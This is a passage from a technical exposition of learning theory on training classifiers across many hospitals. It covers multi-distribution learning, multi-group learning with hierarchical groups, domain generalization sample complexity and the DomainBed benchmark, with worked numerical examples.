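If no rule is perfect, the service can't remove hospitals from the list so easily, because it doesn't know what error rate is achievable at each one. Most methods for this case treat learning as a game between a learner, who picks rules, and an adversary, who spreads weight over the hospitals and tries to put it where the learner does badly.

1. The adversary starts with equal weights on all hospitals.
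2. The learner runs ERM on records weighted in the same way and gets a rule h_t.
3. The learner estimates the error rate of h_t at each hospital.
4. The adversary multiplies each hospital's weight by exp(η × error rate), where η is a small step size, and rescales the weights to add up to 1.
5. After T rounds of steps 2 to 4, the learner outputs a randomised predictor, which picks one of the T rules at random for each patient.

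The update in step 4 is a standard algorithm called Hedge, or multiplicative weights. With n = 100 and η = 0.025, a hospital whose error rate stays 10 percentage points above another's has about twelve times the other's weight after 1,000 rounds.

The proof combines two facts. Let OPT be the error rate of the best shared rule at its worst hospital. That rule has a risk of at most OPT on any mixture of hospitals, so each h_t has a risk of at most OPT + ε on the mixture for its round. Hedge also guarantees that the adversary's average result over all rounds is at most 2√(ln n / T) below what it would have got by always choosing the single worst hospital. So the average error of the T rules at any hospital is at most

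OPT + ε + 2√(ln n / T).

For 100 hospitals, the last term falls to 5 points after 7,369 rounds.

If each round uses fresh records, it needs on the order of (d + n)/ε² of them. There are about 1/ε² rounds, so the total is on the order of (d + n)/ε⁴, which is more than separate training needs for many realistic values. If we set every constant to 1 and leave out logarithms, then with d = 10, n = 100 and ε = 0.05 the total is 17.6 million records, compared with 400,000 for separate training.

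*Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) removed the extra factor by reusing records. The learner keeps one collection of records for step 2 and adds to it only when some hospital's weight has at least doubled since the last addition. The collection is large enough to give accurate estimates for all rules and all mixtures of hospitals at once, so the learner can run ERM on it thousands of times without losing accuracy. Step 3 still uses fresh records, but a hospital of average weight supplies only about one per round, and the noise in the resulting estimates averages out over the rounds.

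Each hospital's contribution to the collection is proportional to the highest weight it ever reaches. The method would save nothing if every hospital came close to weight 1 at some point, but Zhang and colleagues prove that this can't happen, because Hedge changes the weights slowly. A hospital takes on the order of 1/ε² rounds to go from weight 1/8 to 1/4, and at most eight hospitals can have weight 1/8 or more at any time. The game lasts only about log(n)/ε² rounds, so only a logarithmic number of hospitals ever reach 1/4. A more delicate version of the argument covers smaller weights.

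Peng reached nearly the same rate at about the same time with a different method. The number of rounds depends on how widely error rates vary across the hospitals, so Peng runs a cruder version of the learner inside each round to narrow that range, and applies this step repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues point out that Peng's method takes exponential computing time, whereas theirs uses the hypothesis class only through ERM.

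The table gives the orders of magnitude for d = 10, n = 100 and ε = 0.05, with every constant set to 1 and logarithms left out.

| Method | Total examples | Here |
|---|---|---|
| Equal samples from every domain | nd/ε² | 400,000 |
| Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao (2022) | (d + n)/ε² + nd/ε | 64,000 |
| Awasthi and colleagues (2023) | d/ε⁴ + n/ε² | 1,640,000 |
| Zhang and colleagues; Peng | (d + n)/ε² | 44,000 |
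| Lower bound | (d + n)/ε² | 44,000 |

The rate in the last two rows resolved an open problem posed by Awasthi, Haghtalab and Zhao (2023) in *The Sample Complexity of Multi-Distribution Learning for VC Classes*. Haghtalab and colleagues had already achieved the same rate for finite classes, with ln|H| in place of d.

The ninefold saving in the table is too high because it leaves out logarithms, which matter when d is small. Awasthi and colleagues give a lower bound of order (d + n ln n)/ε², which is about 188,000 here. Separate training also needs a logarithm because a hundred guarantees must hold at once, and n(d + ln n)/ε² is about 584,000. The saving is then roughly threefold. For a richer class with d = 500, the same formulas give 384,000 and 20 million, so adaptive sampling saves a factor of about 50.

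The constants matter even more. With the settings in Zhang and colleagues' proof, their algorithm would request about 22 trillion records before finishing its first round. A service that needs an actual sample size should therefore use the formula for the direct method.

### What sharing costs

The randomised output is a drawback in a hospital, where the same patient could get different answers on different days. A majority vote over the T rules would be deterministic, but it can double the error rate, which does little harm at 1% but a lot at 20%. Zhang and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, any method that avoids the randomness by outputting a single rule from the class needs on the order of nd/ε² examples in the worst case, as many as separate training does.

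Adaptive sampling also requires repeated requests to the hospitals. *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling* (2025) treats the number of rounds of data collection, like the number of records, as something to keep low. A service that can make only one request has to use the direct method.

Sharing can even take more examples than training on each domain separately. For a single domain, the number of examples needed falls from order 1/ε² to 1/ε if the label noise is bounded, meaning that each label is wrong with probability well below one half. Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026), in *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning*, proved that a learner for n domains still needs order n/ε² examples under bounded noise, unless it learns each domain separately. A shared learner has to check that its rule is close to the best one at every hospital, and that check takes many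 examples even when the noise level is constant. In the running example, n/ε² is 40,000, while separate training needs on the order of nd/ε = 20,000 examples. Separate training needs fewer examples whenever d is below 1/ε.

The guarantee is weak if one domain is hard. Suppose no checklist gets below an error rate of 40% at a hospital for rare diseases. With ε = 0.05, the guarantee allows an error rate of 45% at every other hospital, even one where some checklist is wrong about only 2% of patients.

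### Groups within one domain

*Multi-group learning*, which Rothblum and Yona introduced in 2021, compares the predictor with the best rule for each group separately. A group g is a set of inputs, such as the patients of one hospital, the patients of one ward or everyone over seventy. The records come from the whole population, so chance decides how many of them, m_g, belong to group g. Write R(f | g) for the error rate of f among members of g. With probability at least 1 − δ, the predictor must satisfy

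R(f | g) ≤ min R(h | g) + ε_g for every group g at once,

where the minimum is over H and ε_g shrinks as m_g grows. The service must know the groups in advance and be able to tell which ones a patient belongs to, both in training and in use. That can be a problem if a group depends on something like race, which the service may not be allowed to record.

ERM on the pooled records doesn't meet this requirement, however many records there are. Suppose 90% of patients are in wards where patients with low blood pressure get worse and the others don't, and 10% are in a ward where low blood pressure is a harmless effect of treatment and only patients without it get worse. The class contains the rule "flag low blood pressure" and its opposite. Pooled ERM picks the first, which is right about everyone in the large group and wrong about everyone in the small one. Its average error is 10%, the lowest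 in the class, even though the class contains a perfect rule for each group.

No rule in this class suits both groups, so the predictor has to come from outside the class. Rothblum and Yona originally assumed that one rule was nearly best for every group. *Multi-group Learning for Hierarchical Groups* (Deng and Hsu, 2024) drops this assumption because it excludes cases like this one.

The obvious alternative is to train a separate rule in each ward, but a small ward has few records, so its rule may have a low empirical risk by luck. A rule for the whole hospital is trained on more records but may miss what is special about the ward. A method for trees of groups has to choose between these two rules for each ward.

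### Growing a tree of rules

Groups form a hierarchy if any two of them are disjoint or nested. Deng and Hsu's algorithm, MGL-Tree, works down such a hierarchy from the top.

1. Run ERM on all the records and use the resulting rule for everyone.
2. Visit the other groups level by level, so that every parent comes before its children.
3. At each group, run ERM on that group's records alone. Compare the result with the rule that the group inherits from its parent.
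4. If the group's own rule beats the inherited one on the group's records by at least a margin, use it for the group. Otherwise keep the inherited rule.

A new patient gets the rule that applies to the smallest group containing them. The result is deterministic, and doctors can see which wards have their own rule.

The margin has to be wide enough that a win on the records is a real win. For a finite list G of groups, Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound apply to each group's records directly, and a suitable margin is

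2 √( ln(2|G||H|/δ) / (2m_g) ).

This margin is twice the largest likely gap between empirical risk and risk in the group. Deng and Hsu use a more general inequality with larger constants, but their proof also works with this margin. Suppose ten hospitals, each with nine wards, pool 400,000 records. The tree then has 101 groups, including the whole population. For the 59,050 checklists and δ = 0.05, the margin is 621 points divided by √m_g. The error rates in the table are invented.

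| Group | Records | Inherited rule's error | Own rule's error | Margin | Rule in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 40,000 | 14% | 9% | 3.1 points | its own |
| Hospital B | 40,000 | 11% | 9% | 3.1 points | the rule for all patients |
| A, general medicine | 10,000 | 10% | 7% | 6.2 points | hospital A's |
| A, intensive care | 2,500 | 30% | 15% | 12.4 points | its own |

General medicine's own checklist looks 3 points better, but a difference of this size could easily be luck. Keeping hospital A's rule is safe, because its true error is at most 3 + 6.2 = 9.2 points above that of the ward's best checklist. Intensive care has far fewer records but a much larger difference, so it gets its own rule.

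The excess risk in every group is at most twice the margin. If a group keeps the inherited rule, that rule's risk on the group's records is within one margin of the best rule's, and estimation error adds at most one more margin. If a group replaces the rule, the new rule comes from ERM on the group's own records, so the excess risk is at most one margin.

Changing a ward's rule doesn't break the guarantee for the hospital above it. The new rule had a lower error on the ward's records by at least the margin, so its true error there is no higher than the old rule's. The rest of the hospital is unaffected, so the hospital's true error can't rise. In the table, intensive care's own rule lowers hospital A's error rate on the records from 9% to about 8.1%. The argument relies on the hierarchy, because when two groups partly overlap, changing the rule for one can make the other worse.

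Training only in the wards gives a weaker guarantee for large groups. If the 90 wards were equally large, each would have 4,444 records, and ERM in each would have an excess risk of at most 9.3 points. The risk for the whole population is the average of the wards' risks, so the guarantee there is also 9.3 points, compared with 2.0 points for MGL-Tree. But MGL-Tree's guarantee for a single ward is 18.6 points, twice that of separate training. MGL-Tree is therefore the better choice if errors at the higher levels matter, but separate training has the better guarantee if only the wards matter.

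Groups that overlap in arbitrary ways need other methods. Tosh and Hsu (2022) proposed *Prepend*, which builds a list of groups with a rule for each. It repeatedly finds the group where some rule most improves on the current predictor, and puts that group and rule at the front. A patient gets the rule of the first group on the list that contains them. Prepend's excess risk bound is of order ∛(ln(|G||H|)/(γm_g)), where γ is the probability of the smallest group, while MGL-Tree's is of order √(ln(|G||H|)/m_g). With constants left out, the bound for the general medicine ward is 3.9 points with the tree and 63 points with the list, if intensive care is the smallest group. Tosh and Hsu also give a method that matches the tree's rate for overlapping groups, but it goes through every rule in the class and outputs a random mixture of as many predictors as there are records.

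### The tree on census data

Deng and Hsu tested MGL-Tree on twelve sets of US census records, predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, has a job, or has public health insurance. The group trees split people by, for example, race, then sex, then age, and had between 54 and 450 groups. They held out 20% of the records for testing, ran each experiment ten times and used several kinds of model, from logistic regression to large ensembles of decision trees.

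In almost every group, MGL-Tree's test error was about the same as or lower than that of pooled ERM, ERM on the group alone, and Prepend. On the California employment data, a tree of logistic regressions did better in almost all groups than a random forest trained on the pooled records. The improvement over pooled ERM was largest for the simplest models; complex models can already adapt to the groups.

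The table shows how many of the 36 smallest groups got their own rule with logistic regression in two of the data sets.

| Data set | People | MGL-Tree | Prepend |
|---|---|---|---|
| California employment | 376,035 | 26 of 36 | 36 of 36 |
| California income | 190,187 | 10 of 36 | 28 of 36 |

On the employment data, MGL-Tree and Prepend mostly used the same rules and had similar error rates. On the income data, MGL-Tree mostly kept rules from higher up the tree and had lower error than Prepend in many groups. Deng and Hsu conclude that Prepend tends to overfit small groups.

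The margins in these experiments must have been much smaller than the theorem requires. In the income data, three of the six subgroups of people of two or more races got their own rule. All six together contain 7,410 people, and for a group of that size the theorem's margin is more than 100 percentage points, which no rule could meet. The experiments are good evidence that the method works, but the guarantee doesn't cover the trees they produced.

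### When every group has a perfect rule

Tosh and Hsu also considered *group realizability*, in which every group has some rule in the class that makes no errors on it. Different groups may have different rules. Ardeshir, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Group-realizable multi-group learning by minimizing empirical risk*, showed that a form of ERM is enough in this case. It searches a larger class, which contains every function that agrees on each group with some rule in H, and outputs any function that fits all the records. For an error of at most ε in every group, the number of records needed is of order

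( (d_H + d_G) ln(1/(γε)) + ln(1/δ) ) / (γε),

where d_H is the VC dimension of the rules, d_G that of the groups, and γ again the probability of the smallest group.

The larger class can have infinite VC dimension, which would normally rule out any guarantee. For example, if each group is a single diagnosis code and H contains only "flag everyone" and "flag nobody", the larger class contains every possible way of labelling the codes. ERM still works because the guarantee applies to one group at a time, and within a group the larger class allows only the labellings that H allows.

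The search, however, is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method for it and most computer scientists believe there is none. It stays hard even when there are few groups and ERM over H is easy. The difficulty is choosing a rule for each group so that no two rules disagree about a patient in both groups. Ardeshir and colleagues suggest training a rule for each group separately and settling disagreements by a weighted vote, which is efficient if the list of groups is not too long.

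Hierarchies avoid the problem because a rule that is perfect for a hospital is also perfect for its wards, and the top-level groups don't overlap. The service therefore only has to run ERM once in each top-level group. If the whole population is one of the groups, group realizability is the ordinary realizable case.

Ardeshir and colleagues' formula has the extra logarithm typical of ERM. The one-inclusion graph removes this logarithm for a single domain. *A One-Inclusion Graph Approach to Multi-Group Learning* (Bergam, Deng and Hsu, 2026) shows that whether it also does so here depends on when the group is chosen. For a group chosen without looking at the sample, the expected share of patients who are in the group and get a wrong prediction is at most d/m, where d is the VC dimension of the rules within that group. For all groups at once, a rate of log(m)/m is unavoidable in general.

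Single diagnosis codes show the difference. With 1,000 equally common codes and 5,000 records, any particular code has only a 0.7% chance of being missing from the records. But on average about seven codes are missing, and at least one almost certainly is. Checking one code chosen beforehand will therefore probably reveal no errors, but looking for the worst code will probably turn up one where the classifier's prediction is a guess.

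### The price of a small group

For groups that overlap freely and may have no perfect rule, Okoroafor (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle*, determined the number of records needed up to logarithms. It is of order

(d_G + d_H)/ε²,

under mild conditions on the two classes. Here ε bounds each group's excess risk multiplied by the group's probability. The term d_G is necessary because a learner that does well both on a group and on everyone outside it must compete with a function that follows one rule inside the group and the opposite rule outside. There are as many functions of this kind as there are groups, so learning which is best takes as much data as learning a class of VC dimension d_G.

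Okoroafor's algorithm uses a search for the best pair of a group and a rule. In general, separate searches over groups and rules can't be combined into an efficient search over pairs unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false.

The problem is much easier if each patient belongs to at most k groups and the service can list them. A tree with k levels is an example, since a patient belongs to one group at each level. The number of records is then of order

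(d_H + log k)/ε²,

and ordinary ERM over the rules is enough. For patients, hospitals and wards, k is 3, so the hierarchy adds almost nothing. At most k/γ groups can hold a share γ of the patients or more, which is 60 groups for a share of 5%. The algorithm finds these groups in a preliminary sample, runs ERM in each and combines the results. For each patient it picks at random among the rules of the groups that contain them, with higher weights for rules that have done well.

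Both formulas give a weaker guarantee for small groups than for large ones. With ε = 0.05, a ward with 4% of the patients has no guarantee, because even an excess risk of 100 percentage points, multiplied by 0.04, is below ε. To guarantee an excess risk of at most ε within every group that holds at least a share γ of the patients, the service needs 1/γ times as many records if each patient belongs to few groups, and 1/γ² times as many with Okoroafor's general algorithm. For γ = 0.05, these factors are 20 and 400.

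Ignoring group terms, constants and logarithms, learning over the whole population with d_H = 10 and ε = 0.05 takes 4,000 records. For a 5% group, the pooled sample must have 80,000 records if the groups form a tree, and 1.6 million with Okoroafor's general algorithm. The tree requires 20 times as many records as the whole population because only about 4,000 of the 80,000 come from the group. The general algorithm requires another 20 times as many because it has to keep the weighted excess risk below 0.05 × 0.05, or a quarter of a percentage point. For finite classes, Tosh and Hsu's slow method needs only one factor of 1/γ. It is an open question whether an efficient method can match this for general classes.

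The sample sizes for the tree of 101 groups and 59,050 checklists can be calculated with all the constants included. MGL-Tree guarantees an excess risk of at most 5 points in a ward with about 61,700 records. If the ward holds 5% of the patients, the service needs about 1.2 million pooled records to get that many from the ward. If the service can request records from the ward directly, as in multi-distribution learning, ERM on about 15,400 of them gives the ward the same guarantee.

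## Covering new domains drawn from a population

The health service with 100 hospitals knew in advance where it would use its classifier. Suppose it now also wants to send the classifier to hospitals that supplied no records and can't retrain it. The old records are useful there only if the old and new hospitals are related in some way. The usual assumption is *two-stage sampling*, in which the service draws n hospitals independently from a meta-distribution P over the whole population of hospitals, then draws m patients from each. Every new hospital is another independent draw from P.

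### Why more patients do not replace more hospitals

The following figures are invented for illustration. The service wants to measure the average error rate of one finished classifier across a country, and the true figure is 20%. Error rates differ between regions with a standard deviation of 0.05, and between hospitals in the same region with a standard deviation of 0.04. Each patient is either misjudged or not, which gives a standard deviation of √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.4. If the service samples equally many hospitals in each region and equally many patients in each hospital, the variance of the measured error rate is

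0.05²/(number of regions) + 0.04²/(number of hospitals) + 0.4²/(number of patients),

where each number is the total for the whole sample. The standard error is the square root of this sum.

| Regions | Hospitals | Patients | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 100,000 | 0.025 |
| 4 | 100 | 10,000,000 | 0.025 |
| 40 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 0.008 |
| 40 | 40 | 1,000 | 0.016 |

With four regions, the first term is 0.000625 and the other two together are below 0.00002, so adding patients from the same regions barely improves the estimate. A thousand patients spread over 40 regions give a better estimate than ten million from four. If the service treated its 100,000 patients as independent draws from the country, it would calculate a standard error of 0.0013, which is 20 times too small. Its estimate is about as precise as one from 250 independent patients. Survey statisticians call this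 figure the *effective sample size*, a term that goes back to Leslie Kish's work in 1965.

The calculation applies to one fixed classifier, but a learner chooses its classifier from the same data. Filatrella, Thobaben and Skoglund (2026), in *A Hierarchical Sampling Framework for bounding the Generalization Error of Federated Learning*, prove a bound for learners whose data come from a sampling tree with any number of levels. They treat a region as a distribution over hospitals and a hospital as a distribution over patients. As in the information-theoretic bounds for a single domain, a coin toss picks each node of the tree from two candidates. For losses between 0 and 1, the expected gap between risk and empirical risk is at most the sum, over the levels, of the average over the nodes at that level of

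√(2I),

where I is the information that the trained model reveals about the node's coin toss. With four regions, the top level contributes an average over only four tosses, and a model can easily reveal a lot about each of them.

Filatrella and colleagues computed the true gap for a test case where the learner averages normally distributed data, and compared it with their bound. The gap is proportional to the same kind of sum as in the hospital example. If every level has the same spread, the bound is too large by a factor of about √(2L) for L levels, or about 2.4 for three levels. The bound requires every node at a given level to have the same number of children. It holds on average over samples and concerns the average error over the whole population, so it doesn't rule out a very high error rate at some hospitals.

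### A ceiling on the error at most new hospitals

Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, ask for more than a low average. They fix a ceiling τ on the error rate, such as 30%, and want a predictor that stays below it at nearly every new domain. With probability at least 1 − δ, the output h must satisfy

Pr[ R_D(h) > τ ] ≤ q, for a new domain D drawn from P,

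where q is the share of domains at which the predictor may fail. The number of domains needed for this is the *domain sample complexity*. The only assumption is that some rule in the class has a risk of at most τ − α at every domain in the population, where α is a margin. Nothing else has to connect the domains.

The error ceiling is fixed in advance because more data can't always lower it. In a single domain, if a learner can always do slightly better than guessing, some learner can get as close to perfect as required. Geisa, Mehta and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a theory of out-of-distribution learning*, prove that the first ability no longer guarantees the second when the test domain may differ from the training domain.

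ERM on the pooled records can select a rule that exceeds the error ceiling. Dwork and colleagues give an example with two rules. One has an error rate of 0.3 in every domain. The other makes no errors in half of the domains and has an error rate of 0.5 in the rest. The second rule's average error rate is 0.25, so pooled ERM selects it, but it exceeds a ceiling of 0.35 in about half of new domains.

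Their alternative is *min-max ERM*, the direct method for a known list of domains. It picks the rule whose highest estimated error across the sampled domains is lowest. In the example, it picks the first rule unless all the sampled domains come from the half where the second rule is perfect. With ten domains, the chance of that is 1 in 1,024. The method doesn't require knowing τ or α.

For a finite class, the argument for the realizable case works one level up. A domain takes the place of an example, and "error above τ" takes the place of a mistake. Call a rule bad if it exceeds the ceiling at more than a share q of the population. As before,

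n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / q

domains are enough to catch every bad rule. Take the 59,050 checklists and q = 0.05, and allow a failure probability of 0.025 for this step. The service then needs 294 hospitals. A further 0.025 covers the error estimates. They are all within 2.5 points of the truth if each hospital supplies about 16,800 records, which makes about 5 million in total. With 95% probability, the chosen checklist is then at most 5 points above the lowest achievable ceiling at 95% or more of new hospitals.

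More records per hospital would shrink the 5 points but wouldn't reduce the number of hospitals needed, 294. With 100 hospitals the same formula covers only about 85% of new ones, and with three it covers none. No formula could do much better with three, because a type of hospital that makes up a fifth of the population is missing from a sample of three about half the time. The hospitals must also be drawn independently from the population. If the service takes all 294 from four regions, the guarantee doesn't extend to the rest of the country.

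### The domain shattering dimension

Infinite classes need a measure of size other than the number of rules, so Dwork and colleagues adapt the idea of shattering. A class shatters a set of domains, at ceiling τ with margin α, if for every way of dividing the set into two parts, some rule in the class has an error rate below τ − α on every domain in the first part and above τ on every domain in the second. The *domain shattering dimension*, written d_dom here, is the size of the largest set the class shatters.

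A small example uses two hospitals, a ceiling of 30% and a margin of 10 points. At hospital A, the 40% of patients with a fever are the ones who get worse, and nobody has low blood pressure. At hospital B, 40% have low blood pressure and get worse, and nobody has a fever. The class has four rules.

| Rule | Error at A | Error at B |
|---|---|---|
| Flag fever | 0% | 40% |
| Flag low blood pressure | 40% | 0% |
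| Flag either | 0% | 0% |
| Flag nobody | 40% | 40% |

Every combination of "below 20%" and "above 30%" occurs, so the class shatters the two hospitals. Shattering three hospitals would take at least eight rules, so d_dom is 2 for any population that contains A and B. By the same reasoning, the 59,050 checklists can't shatter more than 15 hospitals in any population.

The dimension depends on the population as well as the class. If all the hospitals are alike, it is at most 1, however rich the class is. If every rule stays below the ceiling everywhere, it is zero, and the service doesn't need to sample any hospitals. An older measure, the fat-shattering dimension, allows a different threshold for each domain, so it can be large even in this last case and overstate how many domains are necessary.

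The main theorem is about min-max ERM with n domains. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of new domains at which its output exceeds the ceiling is at most of order

(d_dom log²n + log(1/δ)) / n.

The estimated error rates must be accurate to within some ε, and the best rule's error rate must then be below the ceiling by at least the margin plus 2ε.

The proof turns each rule into a function on domains that is 1 where the rule's error is above τ, 0 where it is below τ − α, and undefined in between. Functions with undefined values are called *partial concepts*. The largest set of domains on which these functions take every combination of 0 and 1 has size d_dom.

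1. Min-max ERM returns a rule whose function is 0 at all n sampled domains, because the best rule is far enough below the ceiling everywhere.
2. Symmetrisation, with n imaginary extra domains, reduces the problem to the patterns that these functions produce on 2n domains.
3. Sauer's lemma would normally limit the number of patterns on the 2n domains, but it fails for partial concepts. A weaker lemma, by Alon, Hanneke and colleagues, takes its place. It gives a list of about n^(d_dom log n) complete patterns, up to constants in the exponent, such that each partial pattern agrees with some pattern on the list wherever it is defined.
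4. As in the proof for a single domain, a random split of the 2n domains and a union bound over the list finish the argument.

The logarithm of the list's length is of order d_dom log²n, where the usual version of Sauer's lemma would give d_dom log n. This explains the square in the theorem. For small classes, the theorem can require far more domains than counting the rules does. With natural logarithms, every constant set to 1 and d_dom = 15, it would require about 32,000 hospitals for the checklists, whereas counting the rules gave 294. The theorem is useful when nobody can count the rules in the class.

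The undefined zone is necessary because, without it, a rule with an error of 29.99% and one with 30.01% would count as completely different, and even a very simple class could then produce every pattern on a large set of domains.

### How many domains any learner needs

A matching lower bound can't hold for every class and every population. Suppose each hospital treats only diagnoses that occur nowhere else. A single predictor can then be correct for all the hospitals, and a learner that knows the possible hospitals can construct it without sampling any, even though the domain shattering dimension may be large.

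Dwork and colleagues therefore enlarge the family of domains slightly. They assume an easy domain, where every rule in the class is always right. In the example of hospitals A and B, it consists of patients with neither finding, all of whom stay well. They give each domain in a shattered set a counterpart, which mixes the easy domain with a copy of the original domain whose labels are reversed. The share of reversed cases is (τ − α)/(1 − τ), or 2/7 for a ceiling of 30% and a margin of 10 points.

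The additions leave the domain shattering dimension unchanged, but they create a conflict. A rule with error e at the original has an error of at least (2/7)(1 − e) at the counterpart, so no rule at all can be below 2/9, or 22%, at both. Now let a coin toss decide for each pair which member belongs to the population. By the definition of shattering, some rule in the class is still below 20% at every domain. A learner that has seen neither member of a pair has to guess, and it goes wrong at about half of these pairs. As in the lower bound for a single domain, most of the probability goes to an easy case and the hard ones are rare. The share of failures is then at least of order

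(d_dom + log(1/δ)) / n

for every learner. The bound applies to ceilings below 22%, whereas the upper bound is for 30%. The two also differ by the factor log²n, so they come close to each other without meeting.

Any class that is learnable in the ordinary sense is also learnable in this one. Dwork and colleagues prove that d_dom is at most of order d log(1/α) for every population, where d is the VC dimension. If a class shatters k domains, it contains 2ᵏ rules such that any two differ in error by more than α on at least one of the domains. A sample of order k/α² examples from each domain is enough to distinguish all the rules, so the class labels these k²/α² examples in at least 2ᵏ ways. Sauer's lemma limits the number of ways the class can label them, which bounds k.

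For some classes and populations, the logarithm is unavoidable. Temperature cut-offs have VC dimension 1, but the relation between temperature and outcome at a hospital can be so irregular that the error rate moves back and forth between just under 30% and just over it as the cut-off rises. In this construction, the cut-offs shatter four such hospitals with a margin of 1 percentage point and seven with a margin of 0.1 points.

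The domain shattering dimension of a class is usually hard to compute. The bound in terms of d and α is safer to plan with, since it requires no knowledge of the population.

### When the new hospital is not a random draw

Large research hospitals have most of the records and rural hospitals may have none, so a small rural hospital is often not a random draw from the population that supplied the data. *Rural Readiness* (Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu, October 2026) drops the assumption that domains are drawn from a meta-distribution and lets an adversary choose both the training domains and the new one.

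No fixed limit on the error at a new hospital can be guaranteed then, because the training hospitals might all be identical and the new one completely different. The paper instead sets a relative goal. A rule survives if its error is at most τ on every training domain, and the learner must output a rule whose error on any new domain is at most ε above that of the worst survivor. If the training hospitals are varied enough, every survivor will probably do well at the new hospital too; otherwise the guarantee is vacuous.

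Assume again that one rule has an error of at most τ − α at all n training domains. Apart from logarithms, the total number of labelled examples needed in the worst case is of order

(τ/α²) · n(d + log(1/δ)).

The number of examples needed here scales with nd, whereas multi-distribution learning needs only about n + d. Multi-distribution methods output a mixture or a vote of rules, and a vote may not behave like any single surviving rule on a domain outside the list. About n + d examples are still enough if τ is more than twice the best rule's error and the class contains every majority vote of its rules.

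Fewer records are also needed if a rule can exceed the ceiling at a share q of the training domains and still count as a survivor. In that case, 1/q replaces n in the number of records needed, so 300 hospitals with q = 5% need a fifteenth as many. One of the paper's methods chooses a hospital at random, draws a small batch of records there, notes which rules do badly on the batch, and repeats. It keeps the rule with the fewest bad batches. Random visits soon reveal a rule that fails at more than 5% of the hospitals, but finding one that fails at a single hospital takes visits to all 300.

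This also reduces the number of labelled records needed for the population guarantee. Under two-stage sampling, the total for a fixed q no longer grows with n. The number of sampled hospitals must still grow with d_dom, and the share of new hospitals that may exceed the ceiling increases by q.

Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu show that, in the worst case, collecting labelled records at the rural hospital itself doesn't reduce the number needed from other hospitals until the local sample reaches order (d + log(1/δ))/ε², which is enough to learn from the rural hospital alone. The worst case may be too pessimistic for hospitals that resemble each other, but the theorem applies to any method that doesn't assume some resemblance.

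### Older assumptions about how domains are related

Blanchard, Lee and Scott formulated the problem in 2011 and aimed for a low average error over domains. In their motivating example, each domain is a patient, each example is a blood cell, and the label is whether the cell is a lymphocyte. But as Dwork and colleagues point out, a predictor with an average error of 25% can be always right on three quarters of the domains and always wrong on the rest.

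The objection matters little when the average error is very low. If it is 1%, at most one domain in 30 can have an error above 30%. The average is also the right target for someone who cares about the total number of mistakes, and it is easier to analyse. A record from a random patient at a random hospital is a draw from a single mixed domain, so if every record comes from a different hospital, the ordinary sample sizes apply unchanged. According to *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025), the predictor in the 2011 setting also receives the new domain's distribution of inputs. Dwork and colleagues leave open whether unlabelled data from the new domain can reduce the number of training domains needed.

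Another approach, *domain adaptation*, usually has one source domain and one target domain and assumes that the two are similar. In 2010, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues measured similarity by a *divergence*. In one version, it is the largest difference in error that any rule in the class shows between the two domains, which gives

target risk ≤ source risk + divergence.

If the divergence is 5 points, a rule with an error of 10% on the source has an error of at most 15% on the target. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) gives a similar bound for several sources. It replaces the source risk with a weighted average of the source risks, and the divergence with a multiple of the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution must be shifted to become another.

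Nobody can measure this divergence without labels from the target domain. Many methods therefore make only the input distributions similar, but two wards with the same distribution of patients can still have opposite outcomes. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) notes that such methods often align irrelevant attributes, such as the background of a picture, when these correlate with the label.

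Matching inputs makes more sense under *covariate shift*. *A Primer on Domain Adaptation* (Lemberger and Panico, 2020) defines this as a change in the inputs while the relation between input and label stays the same. Suppose that all hospitals share this relation, and that each type of patient is between 0.9 and 1/0.9 times as common at any hospital as in some reference population. Then, by a calculation of Dwork and colleagues, a rule with an error of at most 30% at one hospital has an error at most about 7 percentage points higher at any other. More generally, their theory shows that if every domain in the population is close to one of a few typical domains, as measured by a version of the divergence that considers only rules below the ceiling, then d_dom is at most the number of typical domains.

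*Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM), which Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues introduced in 2019, looks for a representation of the inputs for which the same classifier is optimal in every training domain. The standard test is Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with artificial colours. In the version that *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) uses, the colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one training domain and 80% in the other. ERM can use the colour because it helps predict the label in both domains. IRM should ignore the colour and rely on the digit's shape, because the best way to use colour differs between the domains.

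Critics doubt that this works beyond such cases. Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu cite theoretical papers by Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021) and Gouk and colleagues (2022) that identify settings where IRM or other general-purpose methods can't fundamentally improve on pooled ERM. Defenders can point to problems where the misleading signal is simple and changes a lot between domains. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) argues that Colored MNIST is such a problem and that many realistic benchmarks are not. Even on Colored MNIST, it measured only a small advantage for IRM. With 500 training examples, IRM classified 72% of the digits in the new domain correctly and ERM 69%. With 2,000 examples, IRM reached 91% and ERM 90%.

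### What the benchmarks found

By 2020, researchers had claimed that dozens of methods beat ERM on new domains. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) suspected that unequal testing conditions explained much of the reported advantage. They built DomainBed, a test suite with seven collections of images, each divided into domains such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. They held out one domain at a time and trained on the others, giving ERM and eight special methods the same network designs, altered copies of the images and 20 random tries at the training settings. They repeated everything three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

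The table shows accuracy on hidden domains, averaged over the seven collections. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) is the closest to min-max ERM because it gives more weight to the domains with the highest errors.

| How the settings were chosen | ERM | IRM | Group DRO | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training domains | 67.0% | 66.0% | 65.5% | 67.2% |
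| Leaving out one training domain at a time | 63.8% | 62.9% | 61.8% | 64.7% |
| Images from the hidden domain itself | 68.9% | 69.2% | 68.4% | 69.4% |

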